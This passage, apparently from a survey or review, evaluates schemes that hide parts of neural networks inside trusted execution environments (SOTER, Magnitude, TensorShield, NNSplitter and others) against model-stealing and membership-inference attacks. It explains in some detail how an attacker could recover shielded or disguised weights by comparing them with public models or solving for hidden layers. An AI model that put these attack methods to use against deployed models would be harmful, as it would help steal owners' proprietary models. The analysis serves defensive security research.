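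4. It searches for the shield that keeps enough labels correct at the lowest cost in running time. If the processor has time to spare, it looks for a stronger shield.

Measurements on AlexNet show why speed matters when choosing layers to shield. Corrupting the weights of layer 19 of 22 (a count that includes steps without weights, such as pooling) changed the label with probability 0.39, and moving that layer into the enclave added 262 milliseconds. For layer 17, the probability was 0.09 and the added time was 1,184 milliseconds. In a test with seven tasks running at once under targeted bit flips, AegisDNN gave the fault-free label 93.1% of the time and missed 1.5% of its deadlines. The GPU alone gave the fault-free label 57.9% of the time. The enclave alone always gave it but missed about 97% of its deadlines.

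This ranking measures importance to accuracy, much as the layer-reset experiments do, so it poorly predicts what a thief could rebuild. Xiang and colleagues want to hide the shielded weights only because an attacker needs them to find the most damaging bits. Li and colleagues list the lack of privacy protection as AegisDNN's limitation.

### SOTER's random draw

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Soter*, protect a model on a customer's device that has an SGX processor and an ordinary GPU. Their system treats each step of the network as a separate operator, so a convolution and the ReLU after it can end up in different places. An operator F may leave the enclave only if multiplying its input by a positive number µ multiplies its output by the same number:

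F(µx) = µF(x)

Convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLU and the usual kinds of pooling meet this condition. A sigmoid does not, so it has to stay inside the trusted execution environment.

The enclave goes through the operators in order and always keeps the first two. It sends each later operator that meets the condition to the GPU with a probability of 80%, after multiplying its weights by a secret scalar. When the GPU returns a result, the enclave divides it by the scalar. For example, if an operator has the weights 3 and −1 and the scalar is 2, the GPU holds 6 and −2. For the inputs 2 and 1, the GPU returns 10, which the enclave divides by 2 to get the correct answer, 5.

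The enclave also scales the results of its own operators before it releases them. Otherwise an attacker could recover the scalar from the ratio between a scaled GPU output and the unscaled output of a ReLU that follows it.

SOTER also checks the GPU's work by mixing in test inputs with known answers. It keeps the first two operators inside the TEE so that the attacker can't tell these tests from real data. It builds new tests by combining ten stored ones to save time, a shortcut that *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies as a weakness.

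With a random draw, the owner doesn't have to work out which layers matter. An attacker can't know in advance which ones will be missing, but anyone who controls the device can see which operators the GPU runs. Each device also makes its own draw, so an operator hidden on one may be exposed on another. Except for the first two operators, the chance that a given operator is inside the enclave on all of three devices is 0.2³, or 0.8%. An attacker may need only one device if restarting SOTER produces a new draw, as the published procedure implies. The owner could prevent this by making one draw and using it everywhere.

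Shen and colleagues scatter the shielded operators for a different reason, to hide the model's architecture. Scattering adds time because data crosses between the enclave and the GPU more often. For ResNet152, SOTER spent 26 of its 154 milliseconds on these crossings, while AegisDNN spent 7 of 147.

### Why a scalar hides so little

A list of weights can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes the length but not the direction. The usual measure of how closely two arrows w and v point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them:

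cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

Replacing w with µw multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the cosine by µ, so the cosine stays the same. An attacker with a public model can therefore see how closely a disguised layer matches its public counterpart. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the length of the disguised weight vector divided by that of the public one gives a good estimate of µ. Any error affects a single number for the whole layer, which further training can correct. In a plain chain of convolutions and ReLUs without biases, the attacker doesn't need µ, because the scalars multiply all class scores equally and leave the predicted label unchanged.

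In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues exploited preserved directions in language models. By comparing disguised weights with public ones, they recovered private weights with over 98% accuracy across the lightweight disguises they tested.

The scalars don't fully protect the shielded operators either. When 80% of operators are outside, a shielded one has exposed neighbours on both sides about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The attacker then sees its input and output, each multiplied by an unknown constant. If the operator is a convolution, the attacker can solve linear equations as before to recover its weights up to one overall factor. SOTER replaces its scalars only after n² inferences for a weight matrix of size n, far more than this calculation needs for a large layer.

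Shen and colleagues' own model-stealing test did not reveal these problems. Their attacker started all unknown weights at random instead of taking them from a public model. Exposing more of SOTER's operators barely helped this attacker, as one would expect if the attack did not use the disguised weights.

### The benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues tested SOTER by shielding a random 20% of the layers and multiplying the others by a scalar. Over their twelve main cases, the attacker's surrogate model was on average 3.76 times as accurate as one built against a fully shielded model, compared with 4.28 times with no shield. For membership inference, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.39. Both of SOTER's averages were the lowest of the five schemes. It also had the lowest membership inference accuracy in seven of the twelve cases: all four on VGG16, three on ResNet18 and none on AlexNet.

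The table averages the published results for each network over the four datasets, including the two networks outside the main test.

| Network | Surrogate accuracy, no shield | SOTER | Membership accuracy, no shield | SOTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.7% | 56.0% | 68.4% | 60.2% |
| ResNet18 | 88.9% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 60.1% |
| ResNet34 | 87.0% | 86.1% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| VGG16 | 86.8% | 81.1% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
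| VGG19 | 86.0% | 83.2% | 67.3% | 57.0% |

Shielding intermediate layers made only AlexNet much harder to steal, and not on every dataset. It lowered the surrogate's score from 76.55% to 37.60% on STL-10, but only from 83.72% to 76.90% on CIFAR-10.

The STL-10 result may have little to do with the choice of layers. ShadowNet, which disguises all the convolutions but keeps none of them inside, had an even lower score in the same case, 35.98%, though it barely hindered the attack in most other cases. Missing convolutions can't explain that score, so the attack may have failed to undo the disguise, or the surrogate may have trained badly. SOTER leads in model stealing only because of this case. Without it, its average ratio is 3.87×, slightly worse than the 3.83× for DarkneTZ and 3.82× for Magnitude. On ResNet34 and VGG19, SOTER's ratio was 4.87×, compared with 5.01× with no shield.

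The membership result looks more convincing, but it depends on an attack that uses confidence scores. On the VGGs, SOTER removed 79% and 60% of the attacker's advantage, while hiding the last layer removed a tenth or less. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much better each surrogate classifies the victim's training images than its test images. Averaged over the twelve cases, this gap was 23.8 percentage points against SOTER and 22.4 with no shield, so the surrogates reflected the training data just as strongly.

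An attacker who knows a record's true label can exploit the gap between training and test accuracy by guessing that every correctly classified record was in the training set. When half the records being tested come from the training set, the accuracy of this guess is 50% plus half the gap. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the confidence attack against SOTER was 50.10% accurate, about the same as random guessing. The gap was 41.21 percentage points, so the simpler attack would have been about 71% accurate.

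### Uneven draws

Layers differ in how many weights they hold and how easily an attacker can replace them, and a random draw accounts for neither. Twenty per cent of ResNet18's 18 weighted layers is about four layers. A draw that picks the four 3×3 convolutions in the first stage hides only 147,456 weights, just over 1% of the network, and an attacker can take good substitutes for them from a public model. The four in the last stage hold 8.3 million weights, about 70% of the network, and take up 31.5 MiB, more than twice what is available to the TEE on the HiKey board. About a third of all possible draws of four layers include none of these last-stage convolutions.

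Choosing layers at random is riskier in small networks. AlexNet has eight weighted layers, so shielding 20% of them covers only one or two. In SOTER's original design, many random draws also select operators that have no weights to hide. Shen and colleagues count 41 operators in VGG19 that could leave the enclave, and only 18 of them are convolutions or fully connected layers.

The benchmark reports one score per case, with no range over repeated draws, so an owner can't tell how bad an unlucky draw would be. The scores vary a lot within a single network. On ResNet34, SOTER cut the membership attack's accuracy from 67.72% to 50.16% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the attack was slightly more accurate with the shield (66.84%) than without it (65.56%). An owner could test several draws and keep the best, but would then be choosing layers by measurement rather than at random.

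### Position or amount?

Zhang and colleagues attribute SOTER's better membership score to its shielding more layers than the other schemes. It clearly shields more than DarkneTZ, which shields one layer, but it is less clear that it shields more than Serdab, which shields four. Counting only layers with weights, SOTER's 20% is about two layers in AlexNet, three in VGG16 and four in ResNet18.

The comparison would be unfair even with equal numbers of layers, because four random layers of ResNet18 hold on average about 20 times as many weights as the first four. Layer count is also a poor guide to computation. In two VGG16 cases, random shields with only 0.10% of the network's operations reduced the confidence attack to guessing. Even the smallest convolution in VGG16 takes about 0.6%, so these shields can't have contained any convolutions, only layers that need less computation, such as the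 classifier or the normalisation steps between convolutions.

To separate the effect of which layers are shielded from the effect of how much is shielded, researchers would have to test every strategy on the same victim model with equal amounts shielded, measured once in bytes of secure memory and once in operations. They would compare blocks of consecutive layers at the start, middle and end of the network with several dozen random selections of the same size, and report the spread of the results as well as the average. The exposed layers would all have to be disguised in the same way, or not at all, because SOTER's scalars might otherwise account for part of the difference. If the random selections still did better than the blocks, scattering the shielded layers would be worth the extra crossings into and out of the trusted execution environment.

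The closest existing evidence suggests that the amount of shielding matters more than its position. When Zhang and colleagues varied the size of each shield, shielding the last layers stopped the confidence attack with less computation, on average, than shielding random ones. However, that comparison accounts only for computation, and late layers need much more memory for the same number of operations.

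## Shielding the largest weights

A designer can also shield individual weights from every layer instead of whole layers. Hou, Liu and colleagues did this in *Model Protection* (2022), a system for edge devices that the benchmark calls Magnitude. It ranks weights by absolute value, so −0.9 counts as larger than 0.5. The TEE keeps the largest 1% or so of the weights and also runs non-linear steps such as ReLU. The GPU gets everything else.

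### Splitting one matrix multiplication

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and a program can treat a convolution in the same way. Magnitude splits the matrix into two that add up to the original:

W = W_shielded + W_exposed

W_shielded has the large weights in their usual positions and zeros everywhere else. W_exposed has the remaining weights, with zeros where the large ones were. For an input activation a,

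W a = W_shielded a + W_exposed a

so the TEE and the GPU can each compute one product, and the TEE adds the results. In this small example, the TEE keeps only the largest of four weights, and the input is (1, 1).

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_shielded | 0.81, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.81, 0 |
| W_exposed | 0, 0.15 | −0.20, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.10 |
| W | 0.81, 0.15 | −0.20, 0.30 | 0.96, 0.10 |

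The TEE has to add the partial results before it applies ReLU. If they are 2 and −3, the sum is −1 and ReLU turns it into 0. Applying ReLU to each part first would give 2 + 0 = 2, which is wrong.

The hidden weights take up little secure memory: one per cent of ResNet18 is about 117,000 weights, or less than 1 MiB even with a list of their positions. However, activations have to cross between the GPU and the TEE at every layer, and an attacker could use them to solve for the hidden weights, just as they could if the whole convolution were hidden. In the late ResNet18 convolution, only about 46 of each filter's 4,608 weights are hidden, so the attacker would need only a few images, compared with about 95 for the whole convolution.

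Magnitude therefore adds random numbers to the activations, as Origami does, and uses each set (a one-time pad) only once. The GPU receives a + r, where r is the pad, and returns W_exposed (a + r). The TEE then subtracts W_exposed r, which it has stored in advance. (The real calculation rounds the activations to whole numbers and works modulo a large prime.)

Preparing W_exposed r takes about as much arithmetic as running the layer. Li and colleagues point out that either the TEE must do this work while idle or the owner must do it on a server and send the results. For ResNet18's first convolution, the stored result for one image is 3.1 MiB at four bytes per number, several times the size of all the hidden weights in the network. Reviewers of the benchmark paper worried that heavy use would exhaust the pads in TEESlice, which uses the same method. Zhang and colleagues replied that a device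 running low could request more from the vendor.

### The argument from pruning

Pruning shrinks a network by deleting weights, and the simplest method deletes those with the smallest absolute values. A network can often lose many small weights without becoming much less accurate. Magnitude instead shields the largest weights. If the network's accuracy depends mostly on them, a copy without them should be nearly useless.

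A rough calculation shows why shielding so few weights might be enough. Each output of a layer is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs. If the inputs vary independently around zero by similar amounts, each weight's contribution to the output's variance is proportional to the weight's square. If the weights also follow a bell curve centred on zero, the largest 1% account for 8.4% of the sum of squares, more than the 7.1% from the smallest 50%. Deleting the largest 1% from every layer would therefore cause an error in each layer of about 29% of the output's typical size (√0.084 ≈ 0.29), and these errors would carry into later layers. Real weights and activations don't follow these assumptions exactly.

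The weights could be ranked within each layer or across the whole network. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the largest weights of each layer hidden. A single ranking for the whole network could select disproportionately many weights from the early layers, because weights tend to be larger in layers where each output has fewer inputs. The early layers are also the easiest to replace with public ones.

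### The attacker in the original paper

Hou and colleagues tested Magnitude against an attacker who retrains the model from its exposed weights. According to Li and colleagues, the attacker in such tests, in the Magnitude paper and several others, reached about the same accuracy as someone attacking a fully shielded model. But the attacker in the Magnitude paper did not start from a public model, and so had no good substitutes for the missing weights.

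According to Li and colleagues, the design works because adding noise to a few weights severely degrades a model. The split also works with noise in place of the zeros. If the exposed matrix has −0.40 where the true weight is 0.81, the TEE can hold 1.21, and the two still add up to 0.81. An attacker would then have to find the false values before replacing them. This should be fairly easy with a public model, because −0.40 stands out when the public counterpart is 0.80.

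### The benchmark at 1%

In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues shielded the largest 1% of the weights and let the attacker replace them with public values. Over the twelve main cases, the attacker's surrogate model was on average 3.91 times as accurate as one made from a fully shielded model, almost the same as when only the last layer was shielded (3.92 times). The corresponding ratio for membership inference was 1.25, compared with 1.28 when only the last layer was shielded.

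The table averages the published results for each network over the four datasets, including the two networks outside the main test.

| Network | Surrogate accuracy, no shield | Largest 1% shielded | Fully shielded | Membership accuracy, no shield | Largest 1% shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.7% | 68.5% | 24.7% | 68.4% | 61.6% |
| ResNet18 | 88.9% | 76.7% | 25.6% | 73.0% | 61.4% |
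| ResNet34 | 87.0% | 51.5% | 24.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| VGG16 | 86.8% | 82.7% | 22.5% | 67.3% | 63.9% |
| VGG19 | 86.0% | 81.1% | 22.0% | 67.3% | 63.9% |

Attackers could also use the surrogates to fool the victim. In ten of the twelve main cases, more than 90% of the images altered to fool the surrogate also fooled the victim. When the victim was fully shielded, between 7% and 26% did.

ResNet34 seems to be an exception. Its surrogate scored 14.31% on CIFAR-10 and 45.87% on UTKFace, about the same as with full shielding (12.07% and 46.16%). Magnitude has the lowest stealing ratio of the five schemes over all twenty cases (3.85×), mainly because of these two cases. Without them, its ratio is 4.15×, close to the 4.24× for shielding the last layer in the same eighteen cases.

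The two low scores are probably due more to failed training of the surrogate than to successful protection. The membership tests used separate ResNet34 victims on the same two datasets, with the same 1% hidden. Their surrogates classified the victims' training images 15.89 and 12.52 percentage points more accurately than test images, almost the same gaps as with no shield. A surrogate that had learned nothing from the exposed weights would show no such gap. A real attacker could also check the surrogate against some of the victim's labels, notice that training had failed, and try again with different settings.

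Magnitude protects somewhat better against membership inference than against model stealing. It removed about half of the attacker's advantage on ResNet18, a third or slightly more on AlexNet and ResNet34, and a fifth on the VGGs. But as with SOTER, some of this protection depends on the attack. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the attack using confidence scores was 67.55% accurate, down from 82.75% with no shield. The surrogate's accuracy was still 39.61 percentage points higher on training images than on test images, so the simpler attack that uses the images' true labels would be about 69.8% accurate.

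### Large weights and changed weights

Shielding the largest weights hides the ones whose absence would damage the model most. An attacker with a public model can replace the missing weights with their public values, so the choice of which weights to shield should depend on how far each has moved from its public value.

Suppose the weight of 0.81 in the earlier example was 0.80 in the public model, and the weight of 0.15 was 0.05. Fine-tuning changed the small weight by 0.10 and the large one by only 0.01. The first output of the victim's layer is 0.81 + 0.15 = 0.96. The table shows what an attacker gets for that output when the TEE hides one of the two weights.

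| Hidden weight | Attacker puts zero in the gap | Attacker puts the public weight in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (Magnitude's choice) | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Against an attacker without a public model, shielding the large weight, as Magnitude does, is the better choice because it leaves an output error of 0.81, compared with 0.15 if the small weight were shielded. Against an attacker with a public model, shielding the large weight leaves an error of just 0.01, while shielding the small one would leave an error ten times as large. Magnitude also exposes the small weight's new value, which contains most of what fine-tuning added.

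This would be a minor problem if large weights also tended to change the most. But if the size of a change is unrelated to the size of the original weight, ranking by size is hardly better than choosing at random. Suppose the public weights and the changes both follow bell curves, and a typical change is a tenth of a typical weight. The largest 1% of the fine-tuned weights then contain only about 1.07% of the total squared change, compared with an average of 1% for a random 1% of the weights.

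In practice, how much a weight changes may depend partly on its size. Zhang and colleagues trained their victim models with weight decay, which pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The published scores do not show how far weights of different sizes moved, so the example is only a likely explanation for the benchmark result.

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that covers all the schemes they tested. The owner trains the whole network on private data before deciding what to hide, so the exposed weights contain private information too. Magnitude leaves the attacker with 99% of the weights exactly as the owner trained them. Hiding the 1% that changed most would make more sense than hiding the largest 1%, but the other 99% would still contain changes from the private training. The size of a change is also an imperfect guide, as the brightness weight in the warehouse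 example showed. Some later systems instead choose weights by gradients or a trained search.

Pruning still influences newer designs such as *DistShield* (2026), which uses it to choose 0.013% of a model's parameters to protect, or about 1,500 weights in ResNet18. *DistShield* reports a tenfold reduction in the accuracy of model stealing, with 11% more computing time in the TEE. A reduction that large would take a ten-class model from 90% accuracy to about the level of guessing. In most of the benchmark's cases, however, an attacker largely overcame the loss of about 77 times as many weights. The two results are not directly comparable, because *DistShield* also disguises the exposed model. Its protection would have to hold against an attacker who compares that model with a public one, weight by weight, and replaces any value that looks wrong.

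### Models with no public relative

Shielding the largest weights should work better when the owner trains a model from scratch and no public model shares its origin, because the attacker has no close substitute for a weight of 0.81. Under the bell-curve assumption, the largest 1% of weights contain 8.4% of the total squared weight, and an attacker who filled the gaps with zeros would lose all of that. Extensive fine-tuning falls in between. If the changes are typically as large as the original weights and independent of them, the largest 1% of the final weights contain about 4.7% of the total squared change.

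Even without a public model, the attacker can learn something from the rule. If weights are ranked within each layer, every hidden weight must be at least as large as the largest exposed weight in that layer. If the weights follow a bell curve, the hidden ones have an average absolute value of 2.9 standard deviations, and most are within about 0.3 of that average. The attacker can estimate the standard deviation from the exposed weights, and so can guess the size of each hidden weight quite well. The attacker mainly doesn't know whether each one is positive or negative. Working out 117,000 signs from a few hundred labels would be difficult, but the attacker may not need all of them to get a useful model.

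The attacker can also keep the exposed weights fixed and train only the missing ones. *MirageNet* (2026) raises this objection to schemes that hide very few weights. The objection also applies to models trained from scratch, although training would start further from the right values and would probably need more labels.

No published test seems to show how well Magnitude protects a model trained from scratch. Hou and colleagues' own experiment comes closest, since their attacker had no public model to start from, and its result favours Magnitude. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark can't confirm that result because every victim in it was a fine-tuned public model. A direct test would train the victims from scratch, hide either the largest 1% of the weights or a random 1%, and give the attacker the exposed weights and as many labels as in the benchmark.

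## Choosing what to shield by measured importance

An owner can also choose which weights to hide by measuring how much they matter, rather than by their position or size. Hiding some weights can make the exposed model useless without retraining, which is enough to stop someone who only copies the file. The attacker in the benchmark fills the gaps from a public model and retrains, so the hidden weights must also be hard to replace. TensorShield measures how well such an attacker does. NNSplitter searches for the smallest change that ruins the exposed model, and SelTZ hides a fraction of many layers to protect training records.

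### A score designed for faster training

TensorShield ranks tensors, which are blocks of weights within a layer, such as all the filters of a convolution. TensorShield's score builds on one from *ElasticTrainer* (Huang, Yang and Gao, 2023), which aimed to speed up training on small devices by updating only the tensors that currently contribute most to learning.

One way to measure a weight's contribution is to undo its latest update and see how far the loss rises. Repeating this for millions of weights would take too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate the effect from the gradient:

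Iₖ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) · Δwᵢ

Here L is the loss, wᵢ is the i-th weight in tensor k and Δwᵢ is its latest update. For small updates, each product is close to the change in loss that the update caused, and the products can be added up. (An update that lowers the loss gives a negative product, so the ranking has to go by the size of the reduction.)

Sun and colleagues found two problems with using this score to choose what to shield. Because it is a sum, it favours tensors with many weights, including some that an attacker could easily retrain. It also ranks a tensor highly even when a public model has one that does the same job.

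### TensorShield's score

TensorShield's criticality score has one correction for each problem:

Iₖ = [(1/n) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) · Δwᵢ] × [1 − cos(f(victim, k), f(public, k))]

The first factor divides the sum by n, the number of weights in the tensor, to give the average contribution per weight. In the second factor, f uses Grad-CAM to produce an attention map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classification. The cosine compares the victim's map for tensor k with the public model's. If the two maps have the same pattern, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero, no matter how much the tensor contributed.

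The following invented example has three tensors. The averages and scores are in millionths.

| Tensor | Weights | Total contribution | Average per weight | Cosine of the maps | TensorShield's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large and late | 2,000,000 | 4.0 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| B, small and early | 9,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| C, medium | 300,000 | 3.0 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

ElasticTrainer would rank A first because of its size. Ranking by the average alone would put B first, although an attacker could download a tensor nearly identical to B. TensorShield ranks C first.

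The second factor addresses a weakness of the layer-reset experiments, in which the first convolution always looked critical even though a public one can replace it. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues found that the first convolution had similar attention maps in the victim and the public model, so its score fell. The maps differed for the first convolutions of the first three stages. In the reset experiments, too, the critical blocks in ResNets were often at the start of a stage.

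The reason for the first factor is less clear. Sun and colleagues cite theory suggesting that very wide networks learn nearly the same decisions each time they are trained, so an attacker could relearn a large tensor. But a tensor with more weights can also take more labels to relearn. A simpler reason to use the average is that secure memory is limited, and ranking tensors by contribution per weight favors those that contribute most for the memory they use.

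The score also depends on more than the tensor it is assigned to. A Grad-CAM map is calculated from the activations at that point in the network, which depend on all the earlier layers, and from gradients that pass back through all the later ones. Fine-tuning elsewhere in the network could therefore change the map for a tensor whose own weights have hardly changed. The timing of the measurement may matter too. Huang and colleagues recalculate importance every few passes through the training data because it changes during training, whereas TensorShield makes a lasting choice using updates from a particular pass.

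### Deciding how many tensors to hide

The score gives an order but not a stopping point. Sun and colleagues set a target: the simulated thief's surrogate should be no more than one percentage point more accurate than a surrogate of a fully shielded model. Testing each possible number of tensors would normally mean training a surrogate for about 100 passes. They save time by looking only at the start of training:

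1. They train one surrogate with every victim weight exposed and one with every weight hidden, and record how the loss falls.
2. They hide the k highest-ranked tensors, fill the gaps with public weights, and train this surrogate for a limited number of passes, such as 20.
3. They compare its starting loss and the speed at which the loss falls with those of the fully shielded case. If the surrogate learns too easily, they try a different k.
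4. Once the two cases match, they reduce the share of weights hidden within each chosen tensor until the protection only just meets the target.

An experiment with VGG16 on CIFAR-10 illustrates the method. With three or five tensors hidden, the surrogate started with a much lower loss than under full shielding, because the exposed weights were still useful. With seven hidden, the loss fell at a visibly different speed over the first five passes. With nine or ten hidden, it fell at almost the same speed as under full shielding, so nine were enough. Across all tests, the method took 10.9 passes on average, 89.1% fewer than full training.

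TensorShield handles membership inference separately. It compares the network's activations for training records with those for other records, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. Activations that score below 0.1 rarely affected the membership attack, so TensorShield adds random masks only to higher-scoring ones when they cross between the TEE and the normal world.

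When the GPU would be faster than the TEE, TensorShield can send a critical tensor to the GPU in disguised form and undo the disguise inside the TEE. It did this for the larger images of STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, where the protection therefore depends on the disguise as well as on the choice of tensors.

### Results on two TrustZone boards

Sun and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They used a HiKey 960 and a Raspberry Pi 3B+, with secure memory enlarged to 64 MB and 32 MB respectively. Attacks on models protected by TensorShield had a relative accuracy of 1.03× for model stealing and 1.00× for membership inference. On the HiKey, TensorShield was on average 4.32 times as fast as Occlumency, which runs the whole network inside the TEE.

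For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield had to hide only about 8% of the weights (roughly 900,000 weights, or 3.4 MiB) to protect the model nearly as well as full shielding. These weights came from both early and late parts of the network.

DarkneTZ failed to stop the theft even when it shielded "four layers" at the output end, which held more than 85% of the parameters. No four individual layers of ResNet18 contain that many parameters, so "layer" must refer to a larger unit here, such as a residual block. The last three residual blocks and the classifier together contain about 86%.

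Surprisingly, hiding 8% worked better than hiding 86%. A likely reason is that the attacker on DarkneTZ gets an unbroken run of the victim's early layers, which still produce the activations they were trained to. The attacker on TensorShield gets more of the victim's weights, but with public tensors between them at several points, so the exposed layers receive activations they were not trained on.

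A similar mismatch lowered accuracy in the transfer experiments by Yosinski's team, but the loss disappeared when the team trained the copied layers on far more images than TensorShield's attacker has. Some of TensorShield's protection may therefore come from a mismatch that more data would fix, rather than from hiding what the victim model learned.

#### The comparison with ElasticTrainer

Sun and colleagues also ranked the tensors by ElasticTrainer's original score and hid them in order until the simulated thief did no better than the target. This reached the same level of security but required hiding many more weights. On average, TensorShield hid 70.32% fewer parameters, a difference equal to 17.62% of the whole model. These averages suggest that ElasticTrainer's ranking hid about a quarter of a typical model and TensorShield about 7%. A third ranking, based on gradients alone, required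 hiding more than half.

On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, TensorShield left out five tensors that ElasticTrainer's ranking had selected. It dropped three because the public model's versions of them behaved similarly, and two because they had too many weights for what they contributed. The overall savings were greatest on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have only ten classes. Sun and colleagues suggest that a public model already contains more of what these simpler tasks need.

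### Does the result hold for a different attacker?

The stealing result of 1.03× follows partly from how the method works. The owner simulates a thief with Knockoff Nets and adjusts the shield until that thief fails. The final test then uses a thief with the same public model, the same kind of queries and Knockoff Nets' settings. Almost any ranking would pass if the owner kept adding enough tensors, and ElasticTrainer's did. It is more informative that TensorShield passed while hiding so few weights.

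A larger query budget could also change the result. The 1% limit allows 1,000 images for Tiny ImageNet and 50 for STL-10. More labels would also help an attacker on a fully shielded model, but an attacker on ResNet18 already has 92% of the victim's weights and may benefit sooner. The selection method adds to this uncertainty because it evaluates shields using the first few passes of training. A surrogate that starts badly and learns slowly under one set of training settings might recover under another.

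No independent team appears to have published an attack on TensorShield. Its designers, Sun and colleagues, assume that the attacker knows how the protection works, but they did not test an attacker who adapts to it. An adaptive attacker could freeze the exposed tensors and train only the missing ones, then train the whole network once the trained tensors work with the exposed ones. They could also label their own images instead of relying on queries.

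An attacker could also exploit unmasked activations. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield ran the critical tensors inside the TEE and did not mask any activations. As in other designs without masking, an attacker could solve for the weights of a hidden convolution whose neighbours are exposed. A few hundred images should generally be enough for the first convolution of ResNet18's third stage. Separating several hidden tensors that run consecutively inside the TEE would be harder, because the attacker would see only the input to the first and the output of the last.

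The membership result also depends on the attack, which searches a surrogate model for signs of membership. An attacker holding the device could instead run a record through the victim model and read the exposed activations. TensorShield's masking is meant to prevent this, but it relies on a fixed threshold of 0.1, and an attack that combines many weak signals might still succeed.

A stronger test would use one attack to choose the tensors and several others to evaluate the choice, including one that uses the recorded activations. It would vary the number of labels from a few dozen to tens of thousands and compare each result with full shielding. Zhang and colleagues would still expect some leakage, because they argue that no selection made after training can isolate the private information.

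### NNSplitter's search for a few hundred weights

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) hides far fewer weights than TensorShield. It changes a few hundred weights in the exposed model, so that a copy is no more accurate than random guessing, and keeps the corrections in the TEE. On the owner's device, the TEE corrects the affected output channels as each layer runs.

A controller and an optimiser together find the weights. The controller chooses one or more filters in every layer, and the optimiser then changes as few weights as possible in those filters while making the network's loss as large as possible. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the altered network is less accurate.

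The optimiser may change only weights that are already very close to a constant c, which is itself close to zero. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, c was −0.0012 and a weight had to be within 0.00008 of it. The TEE can then restore every altered weight to c without a noticeable loss of accuracy, so it needs to store only their positions and one value. For 300 altered weights, it stores 301 numbers instead of 600. To avoid obvious outliers, the altered values must stay within 95% of the model's original range.

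The last column of the table shows what happened when the optimiser changed the same number of weights in random positions.

| Network | Dataset | Weights changed | Original accuracy | After NNSplitter | After random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 275 | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 876 | 92.39% | 10.78% | 91.42% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 782 | 70.50% | 1.34% | 64.34% |
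| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 96 | 68.28% | 1.31% | 56.35% |

The 275 weights changed in ResNet-18 are about 0.002% of the network. When the team chose the filters at random instead of using the controller, but kept the other rules, they had to change between 26% and 125% more weights to do the same damage.

#### Breaking a model and keeping it broken

These results show that changing very few weights can break a model, but not that the model stays broken. Tong Zhou and colleagues tested whether the damage lasts by putting all the changes into a single layer of VGG-11. Changing only the first layer did about as much damage as NNSplitter, but an attacker could undo it by fine-tuning the model on 10% of the training data. Changing only the last layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Spreading the changes over many layers made the repair harder.

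Fine-tuning could still partly repair the model. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data (5,000 images), it raised VGG-11's accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% for the original model. The test has no black-box baseline for an attacker with the same 5,000 images, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining exposed weights helped.

The team also tried clipping, in which the attacker limits all weights to a narrower range to try to shrink the harmful ones. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the limit began to affect normal weights, and never reached 50%.

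Neither attack compares the exposed model with a public relative, and NNSplitter is probably most vulnerable to that comparison. The values it hides are all close to zero, so its protection depends on hiding where they belong. In a fine-tuned victim, the public counterpart of a near-zero weight will usually be small too, so a much larger harmful value should stand out. The attacker could set it to zero or to the public value without any labels. Selecting weights by magnitude at least keeps values in the TEE that are useful in themselves.

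Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, put NNSplitter and Magnitude in the same class because in both, the exposed matrix equals the true one plus a correction that is zero almost everywhere. Their attack scales each column of the exposed matrix by the single factor that best fits it to the matching public column, then flags entries that still differ unusually from the public ones as possible alterations. Fine-tuning on a small labelled set repairs the remaining errors. They report that the attack produces accurate surrogates of models protected by earlier defences. They tested it on transformers, whereas the NNSplitter paper used convolutional networks, but the comparison with public weights doesn't rely on anything specific to transformers.

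NNSplitter may still be useful against someone who copies an app's model file and tries to run it elsewhere. It may also work better for a model trained from scratch, which has no related public model. The fine-tuning test is closer to that situation, though an attacker with more data or better training settings might recover more.

### Hiding the most sensitive part of each layer

*SelTZ* (Jeong and Oh, 2024) divides individual layers between TrustZone and the normal world to prevent membership inference on devices whose secure memory can hold only a few whole layers. As in Magnitude, the TEE adds the two worlds' partial results and applies ReLU. It also computes the network's final output.

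*SelTZ* uses several rules to choose the "sensitive" weights. The main rule selects the weights with the largest absolute values in a layer, while others select the rows, columns, or 2×2 or 3×3 blocks with the largest total magnitude. Jeong and Oh also tried Shapley values, which average a weight's contribution over many combinations of other weights. Exact values take far too much computation, and estimates from 100 random samples did not work on the two deeper networks. The sensitivity score in the practical versions therefore measures the magnitude of weights, not how much they reveal about training records.

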